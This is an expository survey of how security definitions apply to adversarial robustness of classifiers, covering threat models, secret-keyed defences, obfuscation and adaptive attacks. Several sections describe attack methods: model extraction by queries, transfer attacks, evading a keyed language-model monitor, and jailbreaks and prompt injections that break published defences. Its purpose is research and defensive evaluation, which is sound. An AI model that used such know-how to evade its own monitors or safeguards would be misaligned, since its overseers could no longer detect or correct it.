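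A program that computed c(x′) efficiently for every x′ would solve the challenger's problem, but the defender could then deploy it as the classifier, and no attacker could win. People train classifiers because they have no such program. The exceptions are mostly artificial problems, where the challenger builds the inputs itself and keeps a secret that reveals their labels.

For photographs, the oracle that supplies the true label is usually a person. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) defines adversarial examples relative to an oracle, often a group of human annotators. Garg and colleagues add that an error-region game should probably give the attacker access to the oracle as well, since the attacker needs to know when it has found an error.

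Signature forgery doesn't have this difficulty, because the designer wrote the verification algorithm and whatever it accepts is a valid signature by definition. Checking a forgery is a quick computation that doesn't depend on what the message means. Image classification has no equivalent check, since nobody has written an algorithm that defines which images show a cat.

People can still judge the games in an experiment, since a thousand games need only a thousand judgements. But their mistakes limit what the experiment can establish. If annotators mislabel 2% of the altered images and nobody corrects for it, the results cannot confirm that attackers win at most 0.1% of games.

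The usual compromise is to assume, as Garg and colleagues do, that no change within the budget alters the true label. Under this assumption, which Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity, all three conditions agree.

Small violations of the assumption have little effect for a single attacker. The corrupted-input and error-region verdicts can differ only in games where the attacker changes the true label, so if that happens in 1% of games, the two winning rates differ by at most one percentage point. But a security definition covers every attacker in its class, including one that tries to change true labels. The assumption therefore has to hold for nearly every input the challenger might draw and for every change the budget allows.

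### Whether standard budgets preserve labels

At least one widely used budget seems too large for truth proximity. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, such as horse and truck. The usual budget lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. Their best classifier labelled 74% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Extrapolating from many training runs, they predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, however much computation and data a developer used.

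They then showed people attacked pictures that had fooled their best classifier. They estimated that people also reach only about 90% accuracy on AutoAttack's pictures, because roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer fit their original label. One attacked picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to people. Under the corrupted-input condition, a classifier that agreed with people on every picture would lose about one game in ten. The study was small, so the exact proportion is uncertain, but even 1% would make the condition useless for claiming that attackers gain only a negligible advantage.

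Less formal evidence supports this. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), an audience saw two attacked pictures, also within the limit of 8, and chose from a short list of classes. Most mistook a house for a road, as the classifier had, and they consistently mistook the sea for a mountain. With two pictures and no controls, this demonstration shows only that such cases exist.

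*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports a much stronger effect at a larger budget. Its pictures came from attacks on classifiers trained to resist small changes. At a budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the starting picture's category. The classifiers' training used budgets of 1, 3 and 10, so this result doesn't show that those smaller budgets alter true labels. It does suggest that attacks on more robust classifiers are more likely to produce pictures that also change what people see, so the corrupted-input condition may become less reliable as classifiers improve.

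People don't always agree on the correct label either. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust classifiers labelled differently. Sixty people each chose between the two labels for a share of the pictures. People agreed with one another 81.3% of the time on average. Seventeen robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures agreed with people 67.3% of the time.

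The four classifiers used to make the pictures had to agree with people about half the time on average, because on every picture one classifier in the pair matches the person's choice and the other doesn't. The result for the other seventeen is better evidence that robustness to small changes doesn't make a classifier agree with people in general. The pictures were deliberately difficult, so people presumably disagree less about ordinary photographs. Where they do disagree, the error-region condition needs an extra rule, such as a majority vote, to determine c(x′).

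### Whether a distance limit describes real attackers

The set of all inputs within distance b of x is called a ball. Even if every change inside the ball preserved the true label, a real attacker might have no reason to stay there. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, make this objection to a literature in which, by their count, well over fifty papers used essentially the same rules. They sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

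- **Indistinguishable changes.** The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that no person can detect. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need this and found no compelling example.
- **Content-preserving changes.** Somebody streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and alters the video to get past a copyright filter. The viewers will put up with cropping and other obvious changes as long as they can watch the fight.
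- **Non-suspicious inputs.** A person on a banned list wears a disguise to get past face recognition. The disguise has to look like a real face to the guards, but it needn't resemble the person's own.
- **Inputs with required content.** A spammer may write any message that delivers the advertisement, and a malware author may write any program that does its job.
- **Unconstrained inputs.** A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone may show its camera anything at all.

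A ball of small changes fits none of these well. It comes closest to indistinguishable changes, but the one-pixel shift is hard to see and still lies outside the ball. Gilmer and colleagues also examine the stop sign, a common motivating example in papers on small changes. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock it over without knowing any machine learning. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

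The list also affects which winning condition fits. A spammer who writes a message from scratch has no original input, so c(x) doesn't exist, and neither the corrupted-input nor the label-preserving condition applies. The error-region condition still applies, because the filter either labels the message correctly or doesn't. For the boxing match, a label-preserving condition without a distance limit is probably the best fit. Malware is a rare case where part of the judging can be automated, since the challenger can run the altered program in isolation and see whether it still does damage.

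Distance limits are useful because a program can check them exactly and researchers can use them to compare defences under the same rules. If an attacker defeats a classifier with tiny changes that plainly preserve the label, the classifier isn't robust under any more permissive rule either. But a proof that the classifier is robust throughout the ball would satisfy the definition without showing that it is robust to the disguise, the spam or the fallen sign.

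### Dropping the distance limit

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) removes the perturbation ball. The attacker may submit any inputs, knows the classifier completely and has unlimited computing time. In return, the learner may abstain, and it sees a whole batch of test inputs before answering any of them.

There are two possible labels. The learner knows a class C of rules that contains the true labelling rule f. The VC dimension d of C is the largest number of points that rules in C can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is. For example, the class of rules that say "yes" inside some interval on a line and "no" outside it has VC dimension 2. An interval can pick out any subset of two points, but it cannot include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one.

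The game runs as follows:

1. The learner receives n labelled training examples drawn from a distribution P, and chooses a rule h in C that fits them all.
2. The challenger draws n fresh inputs from P.
3. The attacker sees all of this, including f and h, and replaces as many of the fresh inputs as it likes with anything it likes.
4. The learner sees the resulting batch without labels, and decides which inputs to answer, using h, and which to abstain on.

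The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draws, two statements hold for every batch the attacker could produce. The learner answers at most a fraction ε of the batch wrongly, and its abstention rule would reject at most a fraction ε of the original fresh inputs. Here

ε = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

With d = 10 and δ = 1%, ε is about 17% for 10,000 training examples and about 2% for a million.

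The learner achieves this with an algorithm called Rejectron. It looks for a rule in C that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the batch, counting only inputs it hasn't yet rejected. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two rules disagree, and it repeats the search until no such rule remains.

The error bound follows because f is in C and agrees with h on the training examples. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, f would be a rule of the kind Rejectron searches for, so the search would have continued.

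The abstention bound holds because the final abstention rule is simple and never rejects a training example. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and the final rule combines only a limited number of rules from C. A rule that simple, if it accepts all n training examples, will very probably accept nearly all new inputs from the same distribution.

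The result depends on several conditions:

- **Abstention.** If the training data all come from one corner of the input space, no learner can know the labels elsewhere.
- **A batch of test inputs.** An attacker who finds a single error can submit it over and over. The follow-up paper *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) repeats that unlabelled test inputs are provably necessary.
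- **A known class that contains the truth.** C must have finite VC dimension and include f, and f must not change between training and testing. If the best rule in C is wrong at a rate of up to η on both the training and the test distribution, no learner can guarantee that errors and abstentions both stay below √(η/8). For η = 1%, that is about 3.5%.
- **An exact training procedure.** Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the rule in C with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset. For many useful classes, nobody knows an efficient one.

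The guarantee doesn't limit abstention on altered inputs. An attacker who replaces the whole batch may make the learner abstain on all of it. If a service sends those inputs to human reviewers, the attacker can choose how much work the reviewers get.

This guarantee is information-theoretic, so it needs no hardness assumption. However, the bound shrinks only roughly in proportion to 1/√n, which is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. To reduce ε tenfold, the learner needs about a hundred times as many examples. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can do substantially better.

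They also ran a small experiment on handwritten letters. The attacker found letters that a classifier misclassified and submitted thousands of copies of each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, an existing classifier that decides separately for each input whether to abstain, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% on a test set in which half the letters came from this attack. A simplified variant of Rejectron, which learned to tell the test batch from the training data, kept both errors and unnecessary abstentions low. The repetition made the attack easy to detect, so the experiment provides little evidence about an attacker who submits one carefully chosen input.

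The theorem uses the error-region condition but needs no oracle for the truth, because it holds for every possible batch and nobody has to play the game and judge the winner to trust it. The difficulty is instead in justifying the assumption that f belongs to C. For a task such as recognising explicit images, nobody can write down a class of small VC dimension and prove that human judgement is in it.

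### Text

Text has no natural equivalent of the ball. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve the meaning. Both kinds of change are routine in text, though their counterparts for image classifiers, the altered digit and the shifted photograph, may look like exceptions.

In some text tasks a program can still decide who has won, by checking the answer to a sum or running code against tests. There is no such agreed test for "harmful" or "correct". A paragraph on picking locks may be fine in a course for locksmiths and harmful in a reply to someone planning a burglary, so the right verdict depends on more than the words. The predicate φ in the 2026 game for language models would have to settle all such cases.

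A developer can use a second language model as the judge, which makes the challenger efficient again. But the attacker then wins whenever the judge flags an output, even a harmless one, and loses when the judge misses a harmful one. A security proof for this game would bound how often the judge flags an output, but not how often an output is harmful.

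## What the attacker sees and where a secret can be kept

Garg and colleagues let the attacker submit inputs to the classifier and see its answers but not its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it answers. Other attackers may have downloaded the whole model, or may get only one attempt with no feedback beforehand. A security definition has to specify which of these attackers it covers and what those attackers don't know.

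### Degrees of access

Each degree of access is a change to step 3 of the game.

- **White-box access.** The challenger gives the attacker the complete classifier h, including its weights. The attacker can then run h on its own computer and no longer needs an oracle.
- **Black-box access with scores.** The attacker submits inputs and sees how confident h is in each label, for example "cat 71%, dog 24%, toaster 5%". Some services return only the few highest scores.
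- **Black-box access with labels only.** The oracle returns the winning label and nothing else. A face-recognition lock that either opens or stays shut gives this kind of feedback.
- **No access.** The challenger removes the oracle. The attacker still gets the example (x, y) and can still draw labelled examples from D, but it has to submit x′ blind. A malware author is in this position if the victim runs a private malware filter.

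With black-box access, the definition should also state how many queries the attacker may make, because many services limit them or charge for them.

A proof against white-box attackers also covers the other three kinds, since an attacker who holds the weights can compute any answer an oracle would have given. Similarly, a proof against attackers who see scores covers those who see only labels. In experiments, though, attacks that use more information don't always do better. Suya, Suri and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers in *SoK* (2023) and built an improved attack for the case where the attacker sees the highest few scores. It still did worse than existing attacks that see only the label. An attacker can always ignore the scores, so the result shows that attacks using them were immature and gives defenders no reason to feel safer.

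The names of these categories are not fully standard. The US standards agency NIST (2025) includes the training data in white-box knowledge, and uses "gray-box" for everything between white-box and black-box, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. Some designers of defences call an attacker "white-box" even when the attacker lacks a secret key. A definition is clearer if it lists what the challenger gives the attacker.

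### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the value of a key becomes public. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) applies this rule to classifiers. The forgery game for signatures also follows it, since the attacker lacks only the secret key.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) allows a defender to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. In the paper's example of a defense that fails the second condition, the defender adds the same secret list of numbers to the classifier's output scores every time. An attacker who knows roughly what the scores should be can subtract those expected scores from the observed ones to recover the secret.

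A classifier's weights make a poor secret key, although they are the obvious candidate. Replacing them requires retraining, and an old attack may still work afterward because classifiers trained on similar data often share adversarial examples. Replacing a signing key, by contrast, invalidates old forgeries. The weights also affect every answer the classifier gives, so each query reveals something about them.

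Designers have therefore proposed separate secrets, and often cite the number of possible values, which is weak evidence of security. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, about 2⁸⁸, yet people solve such ciphers by hand using letter frequencies. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) protects a network's weights from tampering by secretly reordering the units in each layer. A layer of 64 units has more than 10⁸⁹ possible orders, but the paper does not claim cryptographic secrecy and concedes that simple statistics might reveal roughly which units belong together.

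### Three places for a secret

The defender can keep a secret inside the classifier by drawing a random key once, before training, and using it to scramble every input or to assign a secret code to each label. An attacker with white-box access sees everything in the classifier, including the key, so a guarantee that depends on keeping the key secret fails. Under black-box access, the guarantee can hold only if the classifier's answers don't reveal the key.

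The classifier can instead keep its secret in fresh randomness, making a new random choice for every query, such as a random distortion of the input. Carlini and colleagues count this as a legitimate secret, because the attacker can know the whole procedure without knowing the next draw. The guarantee can then hold even against an attacker with white-box access, but only if no altered input fools the classifier on most draws. If the classifier picks one of ten distortions at random, and the attacker finds an input that fools it under seven of them, the attacker wins 70% of games without having to predict the distortion. *DRIFT* (2025) notes that attackers have defeated defences based on randomness by designing inputs that work on average over the draws.

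Repeated attempts help the attacker. If an input fools the classifier on only 10% of draws, an attacker who may submit it 22 times has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

Fresh randomness is still better than a fixed public rule. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) tests such a rule with the roles reversed. The attacker runs a classifier on power measurements from a shared chip, and the defender adds perturbations to mislead it. At the strongest setting, the perturbations cut the accuracy of one of the attacker's models to 45.5%, but retraining on perturbed data raised it to 56.5%. The paper describes a fixed public perturbation as obfuscation rather than a robust defence, and suggests that a fresh secret pattern for each use is more likely to hold up.

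The secret can be kept with the source of the data. For example, a camera can sign each picture with a secret key, and the classifier can abstain whenever the signature doesn't verify. The classifier holds only the public key, so the attacker may see the whole classifier. The guarantee holds as long as the attacker can't forge signatures or steal the camera's key. Garg and colleagues' construction also uses signatures.

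Signing the input at its source is the strongest of the three options, but it applies to the fewest situations. It stops someone who alters a picture between the camera and the classifier. But if somebody puts a sticker on a stop sign, the camera will sign the photograph of the altered sign. A spammer writes the message himself, so there is no honest source to sign it. An ordinary signature also fails after harmless changes such as compressing the file.

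| Place of the secret | No access | Queries | White-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key in the classifier | Survives if attacks don't carry over from one key to another | Survives only if the answers also don't reveal the key | Fails |
| Fresh randomness per query | Survives if no altered input fools most draws | Same condition | Same condition |
| Signing key at the source | Survives | Survives | Survives |

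### Why hiding the weights does not suffice

An attacker without the model's weights can train a substitute and attack that instead. Adversarial examples that work on both the substitute and the real classifier are said to transfer. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, Hsu and Bishop, 2019) calls transfer a major obstacle to hiding a model behind a service that returns only labels. It reports that attacks using a substitute need zero to ten rounds of queries, while attacks that search through direct queries need at least 10,000 queries, each chosen based on earlier answers.

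In Garg and colleagues' game, the attacker can always train a substitute classifier without querying the real one. It can draw labelled examples from D, and by Kerckhoffs's principle it knows the learner L, so it can run L to get a classifier with about the same ordinary error as the real one.

Queries can make the substitute more accurate. NIST calls extracting information about a model through queries "model extraction", and for simple classifiers it can be exact. Suppose a classifier computes one score by multiplying each of 784 pixel values by a weight, then adding the products and a constant. An attacker who sees the score can recover the 784 weights and the constant with 785 queries, by submitting a black image and then 784 images that each have a different pixel lit.

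More generally, suppose an attack on the substitute g succeeds with probability p, and g and h give different answers on the attack's output with probability η. The same attack then succeeds against h with probability at least p − η. With p = 90% and η = 5%, the attacker wins at least 85% of games.

However, η refers to the altered inputs that the attack produces, which are very unusual. Two classifiers can agree on 99% of ordinary photographs and still disagree on every altered one, so an accurate copy doesn't guarantee a successful attack. The argument against hidden weights therefore depends partly on the observation that attacks do transfer.

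In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) turn that observation into a definition. The attacker sends a batch of inputs without seeing any model. The attack is transferable if every defender within a given limit on computation gets a large share of the batch wrong and flags the inputs as suspicious about as often as it flags natural ones. This includes defenders with hidden weights, secret keys or fresh randomness, so if a task has such an attack, none of these secrets can protect a defender within that limit.

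Gluch and colleagues define the opposite case, and their definition fits Kerckhoffs's principle well. The defender publishes its model and its rule for flagging inputs, and keeps secret only a string that the rule uses. For every attacker within the limit, either the model answers the attacker's inputs mostly correctly, or the rule flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

They prove that every classification task that a sufficiently small circuit can learn has either a transferable attack or a defence of this kind, if the side that commits first can use roughly the square of the computation available to its opponents. For instance, if the attacker's circuit has a size on the order of 2⁸⁰, the defenders' circuits must stay well below 2⁴⁰.

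The theorem doesn't determine which case applies to recognising photographs, and its constants are modest. For one choice of constants, the attack in the first case makes every defender answer at least 21% of the batch wrongly, with flag rates within two percentage points of each other. In the second, there is a defence against which the attacker either causes errors on at most 54% of its inputs or changes the flag rate by at least 0.1 percentage points.

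Queries can also reveal what information a classifier lacks. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (2020) constructs an artificial problem with many secret keys and a classifier too small to store them all. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker with only query access can detect which keys the classifier stores. The attacker then fools the classifier with a change that is small under a distance metric chosen to suit the missing keys.

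### Whether a random secret limits transfer

A substitute captures what anybody could learn from the public data, but not behaviour that depends on random bits drawn by the defender. Shi and colleagues build their counter-argument on this difference. They accept that adversarial examples may be inevitable and aim to make them hard to find for anyone without the secret bits. They prove that their classifier, which hides random codes for the labels, is secure against attackers who see only labels and fix all their queries in advance. The proof relies on an unproved assumption about how well attacks transfer.

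Attack transfer can be measured for a keyed classifier. The defender trains the classifier under two independent keys, and an attacker fits an attack to the first. The transfer rate is the probability that the attack also works under the second.

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) reports this rate for a keyed monitor that checks a language model's internal values for signs of harmful answers. Attacks that evaded the monitor under one key also evaded it under another 24% to 59% of the time, with a mean of 37%. Of 1,000 candidate attacks fitted to several keys at once, 16 evaded four monitors with different keys, and six of those 16 also evaded a fifth. Fitting to more keys didn't seem to improve transfer, although with only 16 cases the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 61%.

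The secret helps, but a 37% chance of evasion is far from negligible. If evading one key were independent of evading another, a defender could reduce the chance of evasion to about 2⁻⁶⁴ by running 45 monitors together. But 45 monitors that each flag 1% of honest requests could together flag as many as 45%. Independence is also doubtful, because the researchers think the remaining transfer comes from answers that trigger only a weak signal under any key, and such answers would evade all 45 monitors.

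A cryptographic guarantee would need a proof that the transfer rate falls to the baseline as the key gets longer. The monitor experiment measures the rate for one design and doesn't test whether a longer key would lower it.

### Keyed defences

Researchers have been building classifiers with secret keys since at least 2018. That June, *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* gave each class a secret code and treated an input as adversarial if the network's output matched none of the codes. In September, *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposed a secret transformation of the input. Its experiments used the simplest version, which shuffles the pixels in an order determined by the key before classification.

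Taran and colleagues assume an attacker that knows the architecture and training data and can see the label for any input it submits, but cannot access the key or any value inside the system. The internal values must stay hidden because, they say, anyone who could see the shuffled image would easily discover the key. Their evidence comes from experiments with two known attacks on the first 1,000 test images from each of two sets of small greyscale pictures.

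Taran and colleagues also borrow a requirement from cryptography, that the key should contain at least as much randomness as the input. The proof that the one-time pad has perfect secrecy relies on this requirement, but it also requires a fresh key for every message. Each of their classifiers has its own key and reuses it on every image, so the long key doesn't provide the one-time pad's guarantee.

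Their reason for excluding white-box attackers, that no secure algorithm works without a secret, is overstated. Certified robustness needs no secret, and a program that verifies signatures contains only public information.

*Sitatapatra* (2019) has a narrower aim. It builds different keys into different copies of a network, so that an attack on one device won't work on all the others. It acknowledges that someone who can observe one device's inputs and outputs can still construct adversarial examples for that device. It also calls individual keys impractical for mass-market products that sell for a few dollars, so many of these devices would share a key, and an attack on one would threaten the rest.

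*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) proposes scrambling images in blocks with a secret key. It describes some of its attackers as white-box. They can inspect the model and guess keys, but they don't have the correct key and can't see the classifier's outputs under it. That assumption could suit a system whose outputs stay private, but not a public service, which shows its outputs to every customer. A later survey of this line of work, *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022), argues that an attacker gets no useful information about the model as long as the key stays secret. This doesn't follow if the attacker can see outputs, because it might find a working attack without learning the key.

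*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim. Its detector converts each pixel value to a whole number and rounds it to the nearest prime above or below, depending on a secret bit for that pixel, so 38 becomes 37 or 41. The detector then compares an image's relation to its neighbours in two spaces, one made from the rounded pixels and one from a neural network's internal representation. Small attacks should disturb that relation differently in each space.

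"Provable" here refers to theorems in geometry. They show that, under stated assumptions about the data and the network, a measure of mismatch between the two spaces differs between clean and altered images by at least some margin, with high probability. If the margin is positive, a threshold can separate the two kinds of image. But the margin is the largest of two computed bounds and zero, so when neither bound is positive, the theorem does not guarantee any separation.

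The theorems don't describe a security game either. Kaul and colleagues first average over random keys, then state that the same bounds hold for any fixed key, with the probability taken over the images and the perturbations. A security proof would have to cover the worst perturbation, because an attacker doesn't pick perturbations at random. A bound on the average over keys also doesn't carry over to each key, just as an average over training runs doesn't carry over to each classifier. If the bounds did hold for every fixed key, they wouldn't depend on the bits being secret. No theorem in the paper uses the attacker's ignorance of the bits to limit what the attacker can do.

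The secret matters only in the experiments. Kaul and colleagues attacked their own detector, letting the attacker know everything except the secret bits. Detection ranged from 84% to 90% across three image sets, compared with about 98% for standard attacks on one of them. Those figures are respectable, but the detector's designers devised the attacks themselves.

| Defence | Secret | What the attacker lacks | Basis of the claim |
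|---|---|---|---|
| Taran and colleagues | Order of the pixels | Key and internal values | Designers' experiments |
| *Sitatapatra* | Functions built into the network | Key and access to the target device | Designers' experiments |
| *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* | Scrambling of image blocks | Key and outputs under it | Designers' experiments |
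| Kaul and colleagues | One rounding bit per pixel | The bits | Geometric theorems and designers' experiments |

No one seems to have independently evaluated these defences. That is a serious gap, because Carlini and colleagues report that other researchers quickly show most proposed defences to be incorrect.

### Obfuscation as a thought experiment

A defender who must hand over the whole program might try to scramble it so that nobody can find the key inside, which cryptographers call program obfuscation. An ideal obfuscator would turn any program into another with the same behaviour, whose code reveals nothing that an attacker couldn't learn by running it. White-box access to an obfuscated classifier would then give an attacker no more than black-box access with unlimited queries. *SoK* describes a hardware version, in which the model is kept encrypted in a protected part of the attacker's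 own computer.

No ideal obfuscator works for every program. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved this in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), using two small programs. The first contains two long secret strings. It outputs the second string when given the first, and zero on any other input. The second program takes a program as input and checks whether it turns the first secret string into the second. Anyone who holds the first program's code, however scrambled, can feed it to the second program and get a "yes". Somebody who can only query the two programs can't tell the first from a program that always outputs zero without guessing a long secret string. The code therefore reveals something that queries don't. Barak and colleagues then combine the two programs into one.

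The counterexample is contrived, so it doesn't rule out obfuscating a particular classifier. Under suitable assumptions, cryptographers can obfuscate some simple programs, such as one that checks a password. A weaker notion, indistinguishability obfuscation, applies to all programs. It means that if two programs have the same size and behave identically, an efficient attacker can't tell their obfuscated versions apart. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 how to achieve this from well-studied hardness assumptions. But indistinguishability obfuscation doesn't guarantee that a given key stays hidden, and the known constructions are far too slow for a large neural network.

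Even an ideal obfuscator preserves the program's behaviour on every input, so the classifier's adversarial examples would remain. Obfuscation could only make them harder to find. The attacker could still run the program to train a substitute model or test candidate inputs, and no server would limit or charge for the queries.

Obfuscation would also weaken fresh randomness as a defense. A program on the attacker's computer has no trustworthy source of random numbers, because the attacker controls the machine and can rerun the program under identical conditions. The program could compute random-looking choices from the input and a hidden key, but the same input would then always get the same answer, so a candidate that passed a test would also pass the final check. Obfuscation would neither help nor hurt a classifier that checks signatures from the source, because that classifier contains no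 secret.

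## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers call an attacker "adaptive" if it designs its attack after learning how the defence works, but also if it chooses each query based on the defence's earlier answers. A malware author who studies a published filter and then gets one attempt against the deployed copy is adaptive only in the first sense, while someone who probes an unknown spam filter message by message is adaptive only in the second.

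### Designing the attack after the defence

Let W(A, L) be the probability that attacker A wins the game against learner L, where L includes whatever defence the designer has built in. Compare two claims about a class of attackers 𝒜 and a bound R:

- ∃L ∀A ∈ 𝒜: W(A, L) ≤ R. One defence withstands every attacker in the class.
- ∀A ∈ 𝒜 ∃L: W(A, L) ≤ R. For every attacker, some defence stops it.

A security definition needs the claim that begins with ∃L. The other lets the designer see the attack before choosing a defence. Suppose there are two attacks and two defences, and each attack wins 90% of games against one defence and 5% against the other, with the roles reversed. A designer who moves last always picks the right defence and loses 5% of games. A designer who has to publish first loses 90%. (Choosing secretly at random between the two defences for each game would bring both attacks down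 to 47.5%.)

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified. It also recommends scoring a defence by the best attack on each image, because an attacker can pick a different method for each. If two attacks each fool a classifier on 40% of images, with no image in common, the classifier's accuracy is 60% against either attack alone but 20% against an attacker who uses both.

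### Choosing each query after the last answer

Suppose the attacker may make t queries to h, and write aᵢ = h(xᵢ) for the answers. A non-adaptive attacker computes the whole list x₁, …, xₜ from the example (x, y) before it sees any answer. An adaptive attacker computes each query from everything so far:

xᵢ = A(x, y, x₁, a₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁)

Both may use all the answers when they choose the final x′.

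An adaptive attacker can need far fewer queries than a non-adaptive one. For example, a filter might give each message a spam score and block it if the score reaches a secret threshold, a whole number from 1 to 1,024. An adaptive attacker who can write messages with any score finds the threshold in 10 queries by halving the range each time. A non-adaptive attacker needs 1,023 queries to be sure of finding it.

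Garg and colleagues' game allows both kinds of adaptivity, because the supremum over attackers is taken after L is fixed and the attacker may choose each query to h after seeing the earlier answers. Shi and colleagues' proof covers only a single round of queries. If the attacker has white-box access to a classifier that uses no fresh randomness, adaptive querying gives it no advantage, because it can compute every answer itself.

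Published evaluations don't always make clear which sense of "adaptive" they use. The attacker in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) is adaptive in both senses because it knows the defence's prompts and decision rules and gets up to ten rounds of queries with feedback. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), an "adaptive" attack is a general procedure that revises the attack text based on the defended system's behaviour.

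### Why testing cannot cover all attackers

An experiment runs a finite list of attacks A₁, …, Aₖ and measures how often each succeeds. The largest of those rates is a lower bound on adversarial risk, but a security claim needs an upper bound. Athalye and colleagues note that one working attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack can work.

Testing a defence against more attacks helps only if the tests are good. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue that many robustness assessments use unverified attack implementations and unequal computing budgets. They built a benchmark that ranks implementations under equal conditions. It can identify the best implementation available, but it cannot bound how successful future attacks will be.

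A defence that passes a checklist of warning signs can still be vulnerable. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, a list of numbers that measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would increase the classifier's error. Some defences make the gradient useless but leave the adversarial examples in place. For example, if a classifier first rounds every pixel value to a multiple of 16, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of this problem, one being that an attack sometimes fails even when it can change the image without limit. They cautioned that the signs might not catch every case. Designers nevertheless began to treat a clean result on all five as sufficient, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that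 the checklist can't be a conclusive test.

A theorem can also leave out attackers by covering only attacks of a certain form. *Erase-and-Check* is a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content it was trained to refuse. It deletes up to d tokens (words or pieces of words) from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a filter on each shortened version. Its theorem guarantees that, when an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of harmful requests, the defence detects them at least as often, on average, as the filter detects the bare requests, because one of the shortened versions is the bare request.

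Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested this defence and five others on six language models with 100 jailbreak prompts that were already public. These prompts were fluent text whose harmful intent lay in the meaning of the whole, so there was no added ending to delete. Changing d did not affect how often they succeeded. Another defence, which flags statistically unusual text, detected nothing in 3,000 records. The attacker in this study didn't adapt in either sense and didn't know which defence was running.

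### The record of re-evaluations

In his 2017 talk *Provably Secure Machine Learning*, Steinhardt described unproved defences as an arms race and listed three years of proposed defences and the attacks that broke them. He argued that a proof ends the race, but only for the threat model it assumes. Researchers have since retested many defences with attacks designed specifically against them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) did this for image classifiers, as Athalye and colleagues had done earlier. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did it for language models. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports the result of another language-model study, by Zhan and colleagues (2025).

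| Evaluation | Defences against | Tested | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | Altered images | 9 | 6 completely, 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Altered images | 13 | 13 |
| Zhan and colleagues, as given in *Beyond Pattern Matching* | Indirect prompt injection | 8 | 8 |
| Nasr and colleagues | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | 12 | 12 |

The two defences that Athalye and colleagues did not break both trained the classifier on adversarial examples. The better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

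The 2020 result is probably the most discouraging for anyone who hopes to establish robustness by testing, because the designers had tried to test their defences properly. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of new defences tested by their designers with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. All thirteen defences in the 2020 study still failed. Designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. The successful attacks used only known tools and were consistently simpler than the designers' attacks.

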